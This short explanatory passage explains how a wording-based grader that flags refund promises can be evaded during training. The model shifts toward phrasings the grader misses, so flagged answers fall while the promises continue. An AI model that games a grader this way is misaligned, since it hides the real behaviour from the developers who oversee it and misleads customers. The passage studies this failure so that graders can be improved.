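A grader may recognise only some wordings, catching "Yes, we will refund" but missing "Consider it refunded". A lower floor would make the first wording vanish quickly and move some of its probability to the second. Flagged answers would fall almost to zero, although the model still promised refunds. The same would happen with the normal floor, but more slowly, so the developer would have more flagged examples for improving the grader.
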